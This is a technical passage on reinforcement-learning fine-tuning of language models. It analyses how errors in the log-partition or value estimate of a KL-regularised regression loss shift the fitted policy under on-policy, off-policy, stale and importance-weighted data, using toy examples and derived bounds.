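When the value is too low, the effective KL strength is 1.59 at A and 1.29 at B. When it is too high, the effective strength is 0.39 at A and 0.86 at B. If there are only two responses, any policy that prefers A is the correct policy for some KL strength. Here, the low value gives the same policy as a correct value with $\tau=1.42$, and the high value gives the same policy as a correct value with $\tau=0.68$.

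Whether an overestimate raises or lowers A's probability depends on which responses are in the data. If A were the only response in the data and the policy could write very many others, an overestimate of 0.5 would cut A's probability to 0.61 times its correct value. When the data include both responses, the same overestimate raises A's probability by 11%.

### Data from the reference model

When the reference model supplies the data, $\pi_V/\mu$ is the ratio of the policy to the reference, and the equation compares any two responses directly. Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for their log-ratios:

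$$\tau(u_1-u_2)=r_1-r_2-L\big(e^{u_1}-e^{u_2}\big).$$

Suppose the first response has the higher reward and the higher log-ratio. The gap between the log-ratios is then smaller than the correct $(r_1-r_2)/\tau$ if $L$ is positive, and larger if $L$ is negative. An underestimate of the log-partition therefore leaves the policy too close to the reference, and an overestimate leaves it too far away. In the table, the KL divergence is about half the correct value for the underestimate and about twice the correct value for the overestimate.

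The average reward moves in the same direction. With the overestimate it is 0.812, higher than the correct policy's 0.731, so someone who tracked only the reward might mistake the error for an improvement. On the objective that includes the KL penalty, the policy from the overestimate scores 0.602 and the policy from the underestimate scores 0.611, both below the optimum of 0.620.

*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* reaches the same equation for one particular underestimate, the mean reward, and gives the pull towards the reference an exact form. It proves that the fitted policy maximises

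$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\frac{L}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the reference model's average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)^2$. This divergence grows with the square of the probability ratio and so punishes large increases in probability much harder than the KL divergence does. The proof compares first-order conditions and works for any underestimate. (If another source supplied the data, the extra penalty would measure the distance from that source instead.) For an overestimate, the sign of the last term flips and the penalty becomes a bonus for large ratios, although the fitted policy is then only a stationary point of this objective and may not be its maximum.

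The extra penalty can be far stronger than the nominal one. In the earlier example, the reference answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time, the rewards are 1 and 0, and $\tau=0.1$. The correct policy is right 99.96% of the time. If the mean reward of 0.1 is used as the value, solving the equation gives $L=0.094$ and a policy that is right only 75% of the time. The effective KL strength is 0.80 for correct answers, eight times the nominal $\tau$, and 0.13 for wrong ones.

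Lowering $\tau$ doesn't remove the extra penalty. The paper shows that for a success rate $p$, the weight $L$ approaches $p(1-p)$ as $\tau$ goes to zero, which puts the effective strength for correct answers near $1-p$. The policy still becomes almost always correct, but more slowly as $\tau$ falls. Wrong answers keep about $e^{-p/\tau}$ of their reference probability, compared with about $e^{-1/\tau}/p$ under the correct log-partition value. This difference is very large on hard problems, where $p$ is small.

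This analysis applies to the paper's training runs on mathematics because in each update the current policy both generates the data and serves as the reference. The researchers recorded the lowest log-ratio in the last batch of each update. Probabilities fell less with the mean reward than with an estimated log-partition value, and the falls grew as accuracy improved. Both observations fit the formula. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers estimated the log-partition value from only 15 other responses per prompt, and the estimate had its own errors.

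Huang and colleagues add this penalty deliberately. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy from exploiting mistakes in a learned reward, so they modify Direct Preference Optimization to penalise both divergences. Their standard weighting corresponds to $L=\tau$. In the toy case, it gives A a probability of 0.624. The regression would produce the same policy with a value of −0.47, which is 1.09 too low.

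An underestimate may therefore give some protection when the reward is unreliable, but it would be a poor way to get that protection. Huang and colleagues prove their guarantee for training on preference pairs with a penalty weight that the developer chooses. Here the weight depends on an error of unknown size and changes from prompt to prompt.

The two papers also describe the benefit differently. Huang and colleagues show that, for rewards between 0 and $R$, the mixed penalty lets a response's probability grow by a factor of at most roughly $1+R/\tau$, whereas the general limit under the KL penalty alone is $e^{R/\tau}$. With $R=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* argues that such limits are uninformative when rewards are 1 or 0. If all correct answers have the same reward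 and a total reference probability of 10%, no policy that multiplies their probabilities by the same factor can make them more than 10 times as likely. The penalties then differ mainly in how fast the policy approaches that limit as $\tau$ falls.

### The second branch under an overestimate

The equation for $\pi_V$ has the policy on both sides. Solving it for the log-ratio requires the Lambert W function, which returns the number $w$ that satisfies $we^w=z$:

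$$\log\frac{\pi_V(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=t(y)-W\!\left(\frac{L}{\tau}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e^{t(y)}\right),\qquad t(y)=\frac{r(y)-V}{\tau}.$$

For an underestimate, the argument of $W$ is positive and there is one real solution. For an overestimate, the argument is negative, and $W$ has two real values when the argument lies between $-1/e$ and zero. A response can then have two different probabilities for the same reward, value and $L$. The proof of Proposition 1 finds where the derivatives vanish, which does not distinguish between the two.

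On the lower branch, the effective KL strength is positive and the policy behaves as described above. On the upper branch, where a response's log-ratio exceeds its target by more than one, the effective KL strength is negative and the loss is concave in that response's probability. At most one response can be on the upper branch at a minimum, because if two were, moving probability from one to the other would lower the loss. A response on the upper branch takes a disproportionate share of the surplus probability.

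Suppose two responses, A and B, have the same reward and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, so the correct policy does too. An overestimate smaller than $\tau$ doesn't change this, but once the overestimate exceeds $\tau$, an even split no longer minimizes the loss. With an overestimate of $2\tau$, the best fit gives one response 91% and the other 9%. The loss is the same whichever response gets the 91%, so which one does depends on the starting point and the noise in training.

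With the original rewards of 1 and 0, A moves to the upper branch when the overestimate passes 0.83. When the overestimate passes about 2.1, a second local minimum appears in which B, the worse response, has most of the probability. For example, at an overestimate of 3, the two minima give A probabilities of 0.97 and 0.10. Gradient descent from the reference reaches the first minimum, but a policy that started with A's probability below about 0.32 would end at the second. An overestimate therefore acts like a smaller $\tau$ only while the error is moderate.

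For language models, the regression can have a second solution even when the overestimate is moderate, because the response space contains a vast number of very rare responses. An example is the toy case with an added response C, which has reward 0 and a reference probability of one in a million, and with the value again set 0.5 too high. One solution gives C almost no probability and A about 0.812, as before, with a loss of 0.097. The policy could instead meet the targets for A and B exactly, at 0.443 and 0.163, and put the missing 0.393 on C. The log-ratio of C would then be far above its target, but only one data point in a million is C, so the loss would be about 0.0001.

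The sharpened policy is therefore only a local minimum. Gradient descent directly on the three probabilities, starting from the reference, still settles there. But if something raises C's probability above about nine times its reference value, the loss begins to favour raising it further. In a neural network, updates on other responses could push it that high through shared weights, though how often this happens in practice would have to be measured.

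When the log-partition estimate is too low, the target probabilities sum to more than one. Lowering the probabilities of rare responses removes almost none of the excess, so the policy has to lower the probabilities of responses that appear often in the data. The loss then has a single minimum. Full coverage in the theoretical sense therefore constrains the policy much more tightly when the estimate is too low than when it is too high.

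### The bound on the policy error

Richemond and colleagues also bound how far the fitted policy can be from the correct one. For every response,

$$\left|\log\frac{\pi_V(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right|\le\frac{2}{\tau}\,\max_{y'}\left|L\left(1-\frac{\pi_V(y')}{\mu(y')}\right)\right|.$$

The proof starts from the earlier equation for $d(y)=\log(\pi_V(y)/\pi^*(y))$, which is $\tau d(y)=-\delta-L\,\pi_V(y)/\mu(y)$. The data average of $\pi_V/\mu$ is one, so averaging over the data gives $\tau\bar d=-\delta-L$. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the offset error:

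$$d(y)-\bar d=\frac{L}{\tau}\left(1-\frac{\pi_V(y)}{\mu(y)}\right).$$

Let $\epsilon$ be the largest absolute value of the right side. Every $d(y)$ is then within $\epsilon$ of the average $\bar d$. If $\bar d$ were greater than $\epsilon$, every $d(y)$ would be positive and $\pi_V$ would exceed $\pi^*$ everywhere, which can't happen when both sum to one. Likewise, $\bar d$ can't be less than $-\epsilon$. So $\bar d$ is within $\epsilon$ of zero, and every $d(y)$ is within $2\epsilon$ of zero.

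In the toy case with the value 0.5 too high, $L$ is −0.373 and the ratios $\pi_V/\mu$ are 1.625 and 0.375. The bound is $2\times0.373\times0.625$, or about 0.47, and the largest actual deviation is 0.36, for response B. With the value 0.5 too low, the bound is 0.30 and the largest deviation is 0.21. The bound is reasonably tight for such a small problem.

The bound is much less useful for long responses, because $\pi_V/\mu$ is a product over tokens. If the policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than the data policy does, the whole response is about 17,000 times as likely. With $\tau=0.1$, a developer who knew only that $L$ was around 0.01 and that ratios could reach this size would get a bound of about 3,500 on the change in log-probability, which is too large to rule out any change of interest. At the exact minimum, $L\,\pi_V/\mu$ equals the residual, so such a large ratio would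 normally come with a much smaller $L$. Using this equality would require knowing the residual of every possible response, including those that no dataset contains.

Richemond and colleagues interpret the bound to mean that the policy is close to optimal if $V$ is close to the fitted value, that is, if $L$ is small. This holds only if the ratios are also moderate. In the solution that puts 39% of the probability on the one-in-a-million response C, $L$ is about −0.00004, so the value looks almost perfectly fitted. But the ratio for C is nearly 400,000, the bound is 28, and the log-probability of C is wrong by 13.5.

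## Why the source of the training responses matters

An offset error changes the policy gradient by $\tau\,\delta(x)$ times the data average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. If that average is zero, the log-partition estimate can be wrong by any amount without changing the expected step. Whether the average is zero depends on where the responses came from.

### Responses from the current policy

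Suppose the policy itself has just produced the responses, so that $\mu=\pi_\theta$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

$$=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

When responses are sampled from the current policy, the gradient of their log-probability averages to zero. The offset is the same for every response to a prompt, so it multiplies this average and drops out of the expected gradient. The expected gradient is therefore $-\tau$ times the gradient of the original objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, so on-policy training moves toward $\pi^*$ whatever value it uses for the log-partition estimate.

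REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, relies on this fact. It samples responses from the current policy and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward minus a number called the baseline. The baseline reduces noise without changing the expected step, so developers can choose it freely. The value in the regression appears in the same place in the gradient, but Richemond and colleagues warn that it is "not simply a baseline". Their responses come from a separate data policy, so the average above is generally not zero, and removing or replacing the value biases the gradient.

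The toy case shows this noise. Suppose the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of A over B, and starts at the reference, and we sample one response from it. With a learning rate of 1, the log-odds of A rise by $0.5(1-V)$ if the sample is A and by $0.5V$ if it is B. The average is 0.25 for every $V$. With the correct value of 0.620, the two steps are 0.190 and 0.310. With a value of 1.120, they are −0.060 and 0.560, so sampling A, the good response, makes it less likely, and only samples of B offset this.

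Unbiased noise can still do lasting harm. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, using a version of the policy gradient that rescales each step. With a baseline of −1, every sampled action becomes more likely, so by chance the policy can settle on the bad action and stop sampling the good one. This happened in 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs at three step sizes, even though the baseline does not change the expected gradient. Their objective has no KL penalty, whereas in the regression the pull towards the reference works against this outcome, though only weakly if $\tau$ is small.

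### The toy case with four data policies

The table gives the probability of A, the better response, after the fit converges with a fixed data policy. Here $\tau=1$, and the reference still assigns 0.5 to each response. The correct probability is 0.731.

| Data policy (A, B) | $V$ too low by 0.5 | $V$ too high by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.604 | 0.832 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the reference | 0.669 | 0.812 |
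| (0.731, 0.269), the optimal policy | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.757 | 0.628 |

The same underestimate can make A too rare, leave its probability correct, or make it too common, depending only on where the training responses come from. When they come from the optimal policy, the cancellation from the proof applies exactly where training should stop. Every residual there equals 0.5, and the resulting effects on the probabilities of A and B cancel.

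An underestimate pulls the fitted policy towards the data policy $\mu$, because the data average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ equals minus the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. A negative $\delta$ therefore adds a penalty of weight $\tau|\delta|$ for differing from the data policy, and a positive $\delta$ adds a reward of the same form. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, the pull on a score is proportional to $\mu(y)-\pi(y)$, the response's share of the data minus its share under the policy. As the estimate is lowered without limit, the fitted policy approaches the data policy.

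An underestimate of the log-partition keeps the policy near the reference only if the training responses were sampled from the reference. When the two responses are instead sampled with probabilities (0.8, 0.2), the underestimate moves the policy too far from the reference, to a KL divergence of 0.138 instead of 0.111.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove a general version of this for updates that raise each response's log-probability in proportion to a weight times the difference between its reward and a baseline, optionally with the KL term included. In the KL-regularised problem, $\pi^*$ can be a resting point of such an update only if the weight at $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi^*/\mu$ for whole responses or the baseline there equals $V^*$. The regression weights all responses equally, so it meets the weight condition only when $\mu=\pi^*$. With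 any other data policy that covers the responses, a wrong value estimate moves the resting point away from $\pi^*$.

### Baselines in off-policy REINFORCE

The same effect occurs when REINFORCE is applied to data from another policy. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) rewrite the plain off-policy loss as a sum of KL divergences that includes $-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$, where $c$ is the baseline and $\mu$ is the data policy. A negative baseline therefore draws the policy towards $\mu$, and a positive one drives it away. In the regression, $\delta$ adds the same term, apart from the factor $\tau$.

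Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, work out where such training ends. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\log\pi(y)\big]$$

for a policy with a separate adjustable score for each of finitely many responses. The outcome depends on whether $V$ is below the data policy's mean reward:

- Below the mean, training converges to a policy whose average reward is at least as high as the data policy's. If developers repeatedly make the result the new data policy, the reward keeps rising to a limit, and it reaches the best available reward if $V$ is low enough.
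- At the mean, only the responses with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-V)$ survive, usually a single one.
- Above the mean, the survivors depend on the starting policy, the average reward can fall below the data policy's, and further rounds cannot recover the lost responses.

In a simulation with 100 actions, the mean reward was about 0.54, and the final policy shrank to one action as soon as $V$ reached that mean. Values of $V$ just below the mean were also risky. Over 40 rounds, runs with $V$ at 0.525 and 0.54 ended with lower rewards than runs with $V$ at 0.5 or less.

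They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on competition mathematics, with rewards of 1 and −1 and eight responses per problem. The baseline was the mean reward of the eight responses plus a constant, and the model that generated the responses was updated every 250 steps. Accuracy tended to improve as the constant rose from negative values towards zero, but collapsed once it reached zero. All seven Llama runs with a constant of zero collapsed, whereas training was stable at −0.1.

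*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports a separate test with stale responses, comparing the lowered baseline to GRPO, a common method that scores each response against the others in its group. The lowered baseline averaged 48.4 over seven mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4. The lowered baseline did better on four of the benchmarks but worse on the three drawn from the AMC and AIME competitions.

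It would be a mistake to carry the threshold of Arnal and colleagues over to the regression. Write $u$ for the log-ratio and expand the square:

$$\tfrac12(r-V-\tau u)^2=\tfrac12(r-V)^2-\tau(r-V)\,u+\tfrac12\tau^2u^2.$$

The first term doesn't contain the policy. The second is $\tau$ times the loss of Arnal and colleagues, up to a constant from the reference model. The third, which is missing from their loss, gives each response a finite target. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) similarly describes the loss used for the Kimi models as REINFORCE plus a mean-squared regulariser.

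The missing term changes which values are safe. When the reference model supplies the data, $V^*$, the exact value for the regression, is never below the mean reward, so it falls in the region where the loss of Arnal and colleagues collapses. In the toy case with data from the reference, the regression with a value of 0.120 gives A a probability of 0.669, whereas the other loss with the same value drives that probability to 1.

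Unlike the regression, the method that Le Roux and colleagues propose multiplies the update for each negatively rewarded response by $\pi/\mu$, capped at 1. It also has no reference model or squared term. Because of the capped weight, a bad response stops influencing training once the policy is unlikely to produce it. In Appendix C, they analyse the variant that puts a capped weight on every response. Without the cap, the weights would turn the data average into an average over the current policy, and the baseline would cancel. They conclude that the baseline's remaining effect is "solely due to clipping". A low baseline then discourages the policy from making a response much more likely than the data policy does, and a high one encourages this.

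Experiments by Le Roux and colleagues seem to contradict the advice to keep the baseline low. With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline equal to the dataset's mean reward gives correct and incorrect answers equal total weight. They trained Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics and got the best accuracy when correct answers carried only about 10% to 20% of the weight, which requires a baseline above the mean. If half the dataset's answers are correct, that baseline is 0.6 to 0.8. The results probably differ because the capped weights bound the gain from pushing bad answers down, whereas the loss of Arnal and colleagues has no such bound when the baseline is too high. Neither result gives a good baseline for the regression, where the reward, the reference and $\tau$ determine the correct value.

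Cao and colleagues argue for a deliberate underestimate in a loss with the KL term. Their baseline is the fitted value, estimated from several responses to a prompt and lowered by a constant. (Their $\delta$ is the amount by which the baseline is lowered, so its sign is the opposite of the one used here.) Without the constant, their guarantee requires the data to cover every policy that training might produce. With it, the data need to cover only the policy that the result is compared against, because the pull towards the data keeps training away from responses that the data cover poorly.

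The constant in their theorem is small, though, and shrinks as the dataset grows. With 10,000 prompts and eight responses to each, it is about 0.004. The theorem therefore supports a small, known reduction in the baseline, but gives little reason to trust a value network that is wrong by an unknown amount on each prompt.

### Stale and replayed responses

Much training falls between using a fixed dataset and sampling every response from the current policy. Generating and scoring responses is slow, and in some applications a reward takes hours. Developers therefore often let one group of machines generate responses while another updates the policy, so the responses come from a slightly older version. They also take several steps on each batch or reuse old responses. In all these arrangements, the offset only partly cancels.

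With replay, a fraction $f$ of the data comes from an old policy and the rest from the current one. Only the old data contribute to the extra term, and they contribute $f$ times their own average. Consider the toy case with $V$ too low by 0.5, where a quarter of the responses come from the reference and the rest always come from the current policy. Training settles at 0.708 for A, compared with 0.669 when all the data come from the reference. The error falls from 0.062 to 0.023, so using a quarter as many old responses still leaves more than a third of the error. Each old response has a larger effect here because the policy has moved further from the reference.

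For a sampler that lags behind the trainer, let $\theta_{\text{old}}$ be the weights that generated the responses. To first order in the drift,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\approx-F\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities react to changes in its weights. The bias is zero at the moment of sampling and grows in proportion to the drift. An underestimate drags the policy back towards the version that wrote the responses. An overestimate amplifies whatever movement has already happened, including movement that came from noise.

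Refreshing the data can therefore correct the distortion from an underestimate over time, even if each batch is out of date by the time training on it ends. In the extreme case, the toy policy fits each dataset completely before generating the next, with the reference model held fixed. Starting from reference data and with $V$ too low by 0.5, A's probability after the first three rounds is 0.669, 0.712 and 0.725, approaching the correct value of 0.731. With $V$ too high by 0.5, it is 0.812, 0.607 and 0.794. Here each fit overshoots the correct value in the direction away from its own data, so the policy swings from one side to the other.

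Close to the correct policy, each complete round multiplies the remaining error in the log-probabilities by about

$$-\frac{\delta}{\tau-\delta},$$

for $\delta$ below $\tau$. The underestimate in the example gives a factor of one third and the overestimate a factor of −1. An overestimate between $\tau/2$ and $\tau$ makes the swings grow. Smaller values of $\tau$ also make underestimates slower to repair. With $\tau=0.1$ and the same underestimate of 0.5, five sixths of the error survives each round. Real systems rarely fit a batch completely before they refresh it, so these factors describe the worst case for a given reference model.

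Taking several steps on one batch adds a further problem. Even when the current policy has just produced the responses, the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over a small batch isn't exactly zero, because its terms cancel only in expectation. These deviations mostly cancel over time if every step uses a new batch, but ten steps on the same batch all shift the policy in much the same direction. A log-partition estimate that is too low then repeatedly raises the probability of the responses in that batch.

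*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related failure in asynchronous training. In a group whose rewards minus the baseline sum to zero, good and bad responses should contribute equal and opposite amounts to the loss. Without a record of the policy that generated the responses, the two sides can enter the loss at different log-probability scales, which makes training unstable. This imbalance can arise even when the baseline is the group mean, so a more accurate baseline would not necessarily fix it.

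### What importance weighting would repair

Importance weighting can restore the cancellation for old data. It multiplies each response's contribution to the gradient by $w(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, which makes responses count as often as the current policy would have produced them. The extra term then becomes

$$\tau\,\delta(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\tau\,\delta(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0,$$

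provided that the data policy can produce every response that the current policy can. The value goes back to being an ordinary baseline, and an error in it only adds noise.

The weights themselves add a lot of noise. A response's weight is a product of one ratio per token, and as Cao and colleagues note, the variance of such a product typically grows exponentially with length. Suppose that at every token the policy chooses between two options with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, while the data policy gave each of them 0.5. The average squared weight is 1.01 for one token, 7.3 for 200 tokens and about 440 million for 2,000. As a rule of thumb, dividing the size of a weighted sample by its average squared weight gives the size of an equally informative unweighted sample, so even a modest difference per token can make long responses almost useless.

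Le Roux and colleagues tested full weights on mathematical solutions of at most 512 tokens. With their usual settings, full weighting was about as accurate as their capped method, but the gradients kept growing as the policy moved away from the data. A limit on the size of each gradient step hid the problem. When they raised that limit from 1 to 100 and used a dataset with 60% wrong answers, full weighting damaged the model. The share of malformed solutions rose from 12% before training to 31% by the end, whereas the capped method still improved on the starting model.

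Capping the weights controls the variance but lets some of the offset's effect back in. In the toy case with data from the reference and the policy at its correct optimum, A's weight is 1.46 and B's is 0.54. Capping both at 1 leaves 27% of the push that the offset would exert without weights. For a language model, how much remains depends on how often the cap binds, which happens more as the policy moves away from its data.

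Importance weighting also needs the data policy's probability for every response. A developer who generated the responses with a known model can record these probabilities, but they are usually unavailable for thumbs-up ratings on text from people or from a mixture of old and undocumented models. The regression was designed to learn from such data without these probabilities, so it depends on an accurate log-partition estimate.

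## Why training policy and value together corrects only part of the error

DRO trains its value network on the same residual as its policy, so training can correct errors in the value. If the value is too high, the policy cannot meet all its targets, the average residual over the data is negative, and the next update lowers the value. With full coverage and enough training, this feedback brings the value to $V^*$. Language-model data rarely provide full coverage, and without it much of the feedback disappears.

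### What joint training corrects

In the toy case with data from the reference model, we can alternate two exact fits. Each round fits the policy to a fixed value, then sets the value to that policy's fitted value $V^\pi$. The rounds below start from an overestimate of 0.5.

| Round | Value used | Fitted probability of A | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.120 | 0.812 | 0.747 |
| 2 | 0.747 | 0.751 | 0.645 |
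| 3 | 0.645 | 0.735 | 0.625 |

The correct value is 0.620 and the correct probability is 0.731, so three rounds remove almost all of the error. The error shrinks in the same way when the value starts too low. A starting value of 0.120 rises to 0.560 and then to 0.610.

The speed depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy. The average miss $L=V^{\pi_V}-V$ is about $-\delta/C$ for a small error, where $C$ is the coverage average $\sum_y\pi^*(y)^2/\mu(y)$. After one round the offset error is therefore

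$$\delta+L\approx\delta\left(1-\frac1C\right).$$

In the toy case $C$ is 1.21, and about 18% of a small error survives each round. If the reference policy answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time, rewards are 1 and 0, and $\tau=0.1$, then $C$ is about 10 and 90% survives. The error shrinks much more slowly for long responses, because $C$ is the average squared importance weight of the optimal policy, which grows with length. In the earlier example with token probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, $C$ is 7.3 at 200 tokens and halving the error takes about five rounds. At 2,000 tokens, halving it takes about 300 million rounds.

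These rates are slow because the policy adapts completely to a stale value before the value changes. It works better to fit the normalising term exactly on each batch and only then update the policy. *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024), which uses a loss of the same form for a different kind of generative model, notes that this order gives the same kind of variance loss that Richemond and colleagues derive. For a policy with a separate adjustable score for each response, this variance is quadratic in the scores. It lacks the second solution that an overestimate can create, and under full coverage its minimum is $\pi^*$. A value network that learns much faster than the policy approximates this order.

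Some of the correction needs no coverage at all. Most value networks add a free constant $b$ to their output. The derivative of the loss with respect to $b$ is minus the average residual over the whole dataset, so training stops moving $b$ only when

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\mu}[e]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[V^{\pi}(x)-V(x)\big]=0.$$

Joint training therefore removes any error relative to $V^\pi$ that all prompts share, but not errors that cancel across prompts. Suppose the data come from the reference, which solves half the problems 1% of the time each and the other half 90% of the time each. Before the policy has moved, the fitted values are 0.01 and 0.90. A network that could output only one number would settle at 0.455, and its average residual would be zero even though it was wrong by 0.445 on every prompt.

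A more flexible network can correct more of the error. At the end of training, the residual is uncorrelated with every feature available to the network's last layer. If one of these features varies with difficulty, the network can also remove errors that vary with difficulty. Whether it does so on new prompts depends on how well the feature generalises.

### The value network learns a moving target

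The value network learns the fitted value $V^\pi$, which equals $V^*$ only in special cases. To find the gap, average the optimality equation over the data. Since $V^*=r-\tau\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for every response, it also equals the data average of the right side. Subtracting this from the formula for $V^\pi$ cancels the reward and the reference model:

$$V^{\pi}-V^*=\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]=\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*)\big].$$

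The fitted value is too low when the current policy is closer to the data distribution than the optimal policy is, and too high when it is further away. If the reference model generated the data and training has just begun, then $\pi=\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the first divergence is zero. The fitted value is then the mean reward, 0.5 in the toy case, which is below $V^*$ unless all rewards are equal. Even a perfectly trained value network therefore starts with the same underestimate as a method that uses the mean reward.

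As the policy moves away from the data, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ grows and the fitted value rises with it. In the toy case, the fitted value is 0.520 when A's probability reaches 0.6, 0.587 at 0.7, and 0.620 at the optimum. If the policy overshoots to 0.8, it rises to 0.723.

Under full coverage, the gap alone does not harm the policy. If the value always equalled $V^\pi$, the loss would be the variance loss and the policy would still reach $\pi^*$. The harm comes when the value lags behind the policy. If the policy moves from 0.5 to 0.7 while the value stays at 0.5, the value is 0.087 below the fitted value. Like any underestimate, this pulls the policy back towards the distribution that supplied the data. A run that stops early also ends with a value well below $V^*$, even if the network followed $V^\pi$ closely throughout.

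When the current policy generates the data, $\mu=\pi$ and the fitted value is $V^*-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is the current policy's score on the original objective. This equals the best possible score, $V^*$, only when the policy is already optimal.

*Beyond Normalization* (2026) makes use of the difference. It replaces the reference model with the recent policy that generated the responses, and shows that the optimal learned term is then directly related to the policy's accuracy on each question. The formula for $V^\pi$ explains why. With the old policy as both data source and reference,

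$$V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[r]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

and with rewards of 1 and 0 the first term is the accuracy. The paper treats the learned value as a free estimate of how hard a question currently is, which suits a quantity close to the mean reward better than one close to $V^*$.

### Sparse data leave the level undetermined

The alternating fits corrected the value only because the probabilities of A and B had to sum to one, which kept the policy from matching its targets. With a few long responses per prompt, the policy can match its targets even when the value is wrong, so the error in the value is not corrected.

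Consider a response with $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}=-100$, a modest figure for a few dozen tokens, with reward 1 and $\tau=0.1$. Meeting its target requires

$$\log\pi(y)=-100+\frac{1-V}{0.1},$$

and this is a valid log-probability for any $V$ above −9. With eight such responses to the same prompt, the target probabilities sum to less than one for any $V$ above about −8.8. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then so does $V^*$, and a value network would have to be wrong by many times the whole reward range before normalisation constrained it.

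The alternating fits then stall. If the value starts 0.5 too high, the policy meets every target exactly, so the residual is zero and refitting leaves the value 0.5 too high, however many rounds follow.

Several responses per prompt determine the differences between their log-ratios but not their common level. For one correct and one wrong answer, with rewards 1 and 0 and $\tau=0.1$, every exact fit has log-ratios that differ by 10. $V=0.1$ gives +9 and −1, $V=0.5$ gives +5 and −5, and $V=0.9$ gives +1 and −9, all with zero loss. If the reference policy solves the problem 10% of the time, the true log-ratios are +2.3 and −7.7.

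When each prompt has only one response, there is no difference in reward between responses to learn from, and a value network that memorised every reward would bring the loss to zero with the policy still at the reference. DRO can learn from single responses only because its value network must predict the reward from the prompt. The network learns the part of the reward that similar prompts share, and the policy fits the rest.

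The value network must distinguish between prompts enough to remove errors that vary with difficulty, but not so much that it fits the differences in response quality that the policy is supposed to learn from. Developers cannot tell from a lower training loss whether the network distinguishes too little or too much, since memorisation also lowers the loss.

### How the two networks divide a residual

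When many pairs of policy and value fit the data equally well, the path of training decides which pair results. A simplified calculation shows how. Take one isolated prompt with one response, and assume that small weight changes affect $\log\pi$ and $V$ linearly. Write $u$ for the log-ratio, $g=\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\|^2$ and $h=\|\nabla_\varphi V(x)\|^2$ for the squared gradient sizes, and $\eta_\pi$ and $\eta_V$ for the learning rates. One step of gradient descent changes the two quantities by

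$$\Delta u=\eta_\pi\,\tau g\,e,\qquad \Delta V=\eta_V h\,e.$$

The residual is $e=r-V-\tau u$, so each step shrinks it by $(\eta_\pi\tau^2g+\eta_Vh)\,e$. Both networks move in proportion to the residual at every step, which fixes their shares of the total. The value takes the fraction

$$s=\frac{\eta_V h}{\eta_V h+\eta_\pi\tau^2 g}$$

of the initial residual, and the policy takes the rest. If the policy starts at the reference and the value at $V_0$, training ends at

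$$V=V_0+s\,(r-V_0),\qquad u=\frac{(1-s)(r-V_0)}{\tau}.$$

The correct value $V^*$ does not appear in this result. The table shows the consequences for $\tau=0.1$, $V_0=0$ and $V^*=0.6$. Each row treats the two responses as if each belonged to its own isolated prompt.

| Share taken by the value | Log-ratio for reward 0.9 | Log-ratio for reward 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | +6.0 | +2.0 |
| 2/3 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
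| 9/10 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Correct result | +3.0 | −3.0 |

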